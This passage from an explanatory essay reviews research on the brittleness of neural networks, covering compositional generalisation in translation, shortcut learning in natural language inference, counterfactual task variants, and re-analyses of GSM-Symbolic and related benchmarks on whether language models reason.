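The experiment may also exaggerate the problem. The network scored 99.7 BLEU on the training sentences that supplied the frames, so it had practically memorised them, and the test then put unfamiliar phrases into those sentences. Some of the resulting sentences were odd, such as one about a man who gets sick from eating "all of the peanut butter on the ball". The Transformer wrongly translated "ball" there as a playing field, but the error may come from a preference for plausible sentences as well as from difficulty with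 new phrases. Still, the network translated nearly three-quarters of the phrases correctly, and it could not have done this by recalling whole phrases, because almost all of them were new.

### Larger models and more varied data

It was long unclear whether larger models would combine known parts better. One common test is to turn questions into formal database queries. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that more training data kept helping, but new combinations remained difficult with every amount of it. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which fine-tuned models generally got no better, or even worse, as they grew. Models that learned from examples in the prompt did improve with size, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

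More recent results are more favourable to larger networks. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy on compositional tasks rose consistently as the networks became wider or deeper, and cites a 2025 study with the same finding.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which combinations of visual features appeared in the training images. Models recognised new combinations better when the training combinations were more diverse, but adding more images alone was not enough. Fadaee's experiments with added sentences could not separate the effects of the amount and diversity of data for words. The image result makes it more plausible that varied contexts also help translation, but it does not replace a test on text.

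A robot experiment supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a robot learned a third of the possible commands and was then tested on the rest. Its success on the untrained commands fell from 85.1 to 29 per cent when the researchers reduced the vocabulary from 17 words to 11. But this also cut the number of trained commands from 60 to 16, so the robot had fewer examples as well as less varied ones.

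For LLM translators, the closest evidence is *Compositional Translation* (2025), which has a language model translate parts of a sentence before the whole. In 15 translation directions involving languages with little data, this worked better than giving the model similar example translations. The models evidently did not make full use of their ability to translate the parts when they translated the sentence in one go. The benefit may be smaller in widely used languages, where the training data contains far more of the possible combinations.

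### A narrower argument

Fadaee and Monz's argument is much stronger if it is limited to errors. If a system combines meanings reliably, an unrelated edit should not make it mistranslate a word it had translated correctly. Rephrasings don't violate this requirement, but changing "relieved" to "easier" does, and so does changing the translation to say that Taylor keeps the promise. These errors support the weaker conclusion that the models combined meanings unreliably, not that they didn't combine them at all.

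Even then, the error is sometimes in the sense of a single word rather than in how the words are combined. "I am easier and modest" has the right structure but the wrong sense of one word. Similarly, Li and colleagues report that a network translated a basketball player's "appearance rate" as his looks, although "appearance" and "rate" had each occurred more than 27,000 times in training. Such errors resemble the "hot spring" case. In the "45-year-old coach", by contrast, the model translated the number and the vehicle correctly but connected them wrongly. That is a failure of composition in the strict sense, as are the misplaced modifiers in CoGnition. Fadaee and Monz did not count the two kinds of error separately, so it is unclear how much of the volatility they found was due to composition.

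Researchers could learn more by examining probabilities as well as outputs. With an open model, they could compare the scores of several correct and several wrong translations before and after an edit. If only the correct ones swapped places, the change would not be evidence about whether the model combines meanings correctly. If an irrelevant edit moved a wrong translation from far behind to first place, a near-tie could not explain the change. This test would also work on open LLM translators, for which nobody appears to have measured how many unstable translations are errors.

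## Does the same fragility affect reasoning in language models?

Google Translate chose the wrong sense of "spring" because "hot spring" is a familiar phrase. A network can learn to rely on patterns like this in any task it learns from examples. The reliance shows only when an example breaks the pattern without changing the task.

Since the late 2010s, researchers have built tests of this kind for logical inference, arithmetic and school mathematics. A model may get an edited problem wrong because it lacks the required ability or applies it unreliably, for instance mainly in familiar settings. The test may also measure something else, such as how the model interprets an ambiguous question. A drop in the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it isn't enough to support the conclusion some researchers have drawn that language models do not reason. Follow-up experiments are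 often more informative.

### Shortcuts in judging inferences

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The standard datasets contain unintended clues to the answers, which researchers call annotation artefacts. For example, the word "not" often appears in pairs that contradict each other. In 2018, two groups showed that a model could do far better than chance on these datasets without seeing the premise.

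McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen looked for shortcuts based on sentence structure in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The broadest is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. MNLI, a training set of about 393,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, contained 2,158 pairs in which this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 in which it fails. In 133 of the 261, the premise contained a negation and the hypothesis did not, so a network could learn a second shortcut for those pairs and still use the first elsewhere.

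The researchers then generated 30,000 test pairs, half of which broke the shortcuts, and tested four networks trained on MNLI, including BERT, one of the best at the time. All four were almost always right when the shortcuts worked. When the shortcuts failed, accuracy was below 10 per cent in most cases, although guessing would have given 50. For every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT wrongly judged that the first sentence implied the second. These swaps are grammatical and have a clear meaning, unlike most of the scrambled sentences that Parthasarathi and colleagues gave to translation models, so the errors are easier to interpret.

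To find out whether the networks lacked the necessary ability, McCoy and colleagues retrained them with 30,000 additional pairs of the same kinds as the test pairs, but not taken from the test. Most of the networks then did very well. The exception was a network whose design ignores word order, which still failed wherever the answer depended on word order because it lacked the ability to use it. BERT had the necessary ability, since earlier work had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to use this information.

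However, the retraining did not always teach BERT the general rule. In another experiment, the researchers left some kinds of sentence pairs out of the additional data and tested BERT on those. BERT handled some of them well, but it got every pair wrong in which a passive sentence implied the hypothesis. Most of the passive sentences in the additional data did not imply their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut.

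The test was also hard for crowd workers, who were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for three linguists. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis, so they were probably not using the same shortcuts as the networks.

### Rare versions of familiar tasks

The training data of large language models covers so many tasks that it's hard to find a new one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the conventions of 11 familiar tasks, including two-digit addition, which they set in unusual number bases. In base 9, "10" stands for nine, so 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, but the method of adding and carrying is the same.

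GPT-4 usually interpreted the changed convention correctly. When the researchers asked which number comes next in base 9, for example, it was right 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it added correctly when prompted to work step by step.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
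| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-4 could apply the general method to other bases, since 16 examples cannot contain the answers to a thousand test questions. The first row therefore shows that it applied the method unreliably without help, rather than that it had only memorised sums in base 10. When it had no examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are common in computing.

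Other tasks gave stronger evidence of a missing ability. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the opening moves of a chess game were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting positions. Its accuracy fell from 88 to 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although it always gave the pieces' positions correctly. When predicting the output of programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy fell from 74 to 25 per cent. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

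Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, saw a similar benefit from examples when they asked a later model, DeepSeek-R1, whether Chinese sentences were ambiguous. Its score, which combines accuracy on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, rose from 63 to 87 out of 100 when the prompt included relevant labelled examples. A far smaller model trained on such labels scored 92. The smaller model is unlikely to understand Chinese better than DeepSeek-R1, so the test probably measures in part how well a model has learned the annotators' idea of ambiguity.

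A language model's accuracy depends on the probability of the correct answer as well as the familiarity of the task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word should be less accurate when the correct output is improbable text, even if the task has only one correct answer. They tested this with simple ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97 and 53 per cent.

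Some of the errors resemble those of translation models. The correct decoding of one coded message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". In another task, GPT-4 had to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it in a meaningless string of words. It instead produced a fluent sentence about flying with a few kinds, much as translation models turned scrambled English into normal sentences.

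GPT-4 could hardly have reversed half of the improbable lists by guessing, so it had some ability to do the task, but it applied this ability less reliably when the correct output was improbable. These results are three years old, and GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 would perform.

### New numbers in school mathematics

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, published in 2021. Because the problems are public, models may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. In a second test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows percentage scores for some of the 25 models tested.

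| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, tuned for instructions) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion, tuned for instructions) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took the lower scores, and the variation between versions of the same problem, as signs that models do not reason logically. They hypothesize that models "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

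The effect of new numbers turned out to be weak evidence for this. In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) calculate how much a score should vary by chance. If a model answers each of $N$ questions correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is:

$$\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}$$

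For Llama 3, with 100 questions and a probability of 0.746, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.4. The standard deviation across the 50 versions of the test was only 2.9, probably because some problems are easy in every version and others are always hard, whereas the formula treats all problems as equally hard. If models sometimes make arithmetic mistakes, as people do, the variation needs no further explanation.

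The new problems also contained larger numbers. One of the originals involves 62 toys, but its template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From tests of plain addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimate that a Phi-3.5 model would get every sum in this problem right 82 per cent of the time with the template's numbers and 87 per cent of the time with numbers closer to the original. That five-point difference is almost as large as the model's whole drop on the new problems, from 88 to 82 per cent. For Llama 3, the estimated difference was less than one point.

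*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight had a significant change in accuracy on the new problems, and in four of those the change was no longer significant once the researchers took the size of the numbers into account.

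A result that isn't statistically significant can still be real. In the original table, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the new problems, which is hard to attribute to chance. But larger numbers in the problems would also lower most models' scores. The count is also not fully reliable, because the table lists identical scores for several pairs of related models, probably because of a copying error.

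For the models that did get significantly worse, Długosz and colleagues looked for the cause by changing the format of the solved examples in the prompt:

- **Arithmetic** probably explains the drop for Phi-2. It disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the calculations.
- **Keeping track of quantities** seems to have been the difficulty for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Its drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities and the goal under separate headings.
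- **Learned patterns** were the only explanation the researchers could find for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics.
- **The answer format** caused problems for a Llama 3 model, which often gave no answer when the examples used an unfamiliar layout.

The researchers present these explanations as hypotheses because they did not examine the models' internal calculations. Still, the same drop in score likely had different causes in different models, and only some of those causes involve reasoning. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

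### Irrelevant clauses

Accuracy dropped much more after an irrelevant clause was added, and neither chance nor larger numbers can explain this. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained similar problems in which such a remark called for subtraction. If so, the remark acted like an attractor in translation.

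Llama 3 and some other models did no better when given eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, although certain weaker models improved considerably.

Another explanation is that the models took the clause as a hint. People rarely mention a detail in a mathematics problem unless it matters, so a solver might reasonably assume that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Since the original problems with irrelevant clauses were not public, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

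GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant. For instance, it rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets were later "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could well change the number of points. It accepted a clause about a bulk discount that did not apply to the quantity in the problem. On the remaining 117 problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

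This is good evidence that much of the original drop came from unclear questions. It also suggests that the 2024 version of GPT-4o used in the test could already ignore irrelevant information. But the filter may have made the test too easy. GPT-5.5 kept only 12 per cent of the clauses, and it may have rejected some because they tend to mislead language models, even though they would not mislead a person. Claude Opus, the other judge, agreed with it only weakly and would have kept more. The drop was close to zero with either model's selection, which makes the result somewhat more convincing.

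Ambiguity doesn't explain every error in the original study either. One problem lists what school supplies "now" cost, adds that prices were 10 per cent lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay now. o1-preview wrongly reduced the prices by 10 per cent and gave last year's total. Neither study tested people on these problems, so we don't know how often a schoolchild would make the same mistake.

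### Small edits to French questions

Spelling edits avoid most of these difficulties because they change neither the numbers nor the logic of a question. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, October 2026) tests language models on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. The 4,200 questions cover seven tasks, including mathematics, natural language inference and reading comprehension. Each question has a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one. In the heavier version, about 5 per cent of the words are missing an apostrophe, or about 10 per cent have a missing accent or a typing error. Two language models checked that the edits preserved the meaning, and human annotators reviewed a sample.

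The researchers tested six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With the heavier edits, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Typing errors did the most harm, lowering accuracy by up to 4 points. The most accurate model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, fell from 80.7 to 80.0 per cent.

Individual answers could still change. On a question about dividing 30,000 by 10 and then by 10 again, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters correctly chose 300 after the researchers removed the accents from two words, but chose a wrong answer after they removed them from a third as well. Such changes were concentrated in the quarter of correctly answered questions where the model's two most probable answers were closest in probability. Near-ties can also make translations change in this way.

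The models answered most of the edited questions correctly, which suggests that they had the necessary abilities but were unreliable on questions where they were already uncertain. The results probably understate what the models can do, because the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options instead of letting the models write out their reasoning. None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026.

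### From brittleness to an absence of reasoning

The argument that language models only match patterns and don't reason resembles Fadaee and Monz's argument about compositionality. The premise is that a system that reasons would still answer correctly after any edit that leaves the problem's logic unchanged. Language models sometimes answer such edited problems incorrectly.

People do not meet this standard either. They make arithmetic mistakes when the numbers change, and they misread sentences. In an experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some answered that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence does not say so. They had apparently kept a familiar reading of the first few words after the rest of the sentence ruled it out.

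Wu and colleagues distinguish between having an ability and using it well under pressure, because they expect people to adapt to changed conventions if they have enough time. They did not test this expectation on people, but the distinction can also apply to models. GPT-4's success in base 9 after 16 examples suggests that its poor result without examples understated what it could do.

The strongest evidence that AI systems can reason comes from mathematics. *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, so repeating a memorised solution doesn't count. In 2026, AI models solved long-open mathematical problems, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the results. Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models cannot simply have repeated solutions from their training data, and their proofs therefore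 meet the *GSM-Symbolic* definition.

A system can produce a correct proof without reasoning reliably, because Lean rejects faulty proofs and the system can fail many times before it succeeds. The same system might be misled by an irrelevant clause in an easier problem. Translation has no equivalent of Lean. Language models can compare candidate translations and choose the best, but the automatic metrics that gave higher scores to literal translations of idioms show that automatic evaluation can repeat the translator's mistakes. An LLM translator that usually chooses the right sense of "spring" may therefore have no dependable way to detect when it chooses the wrong one.
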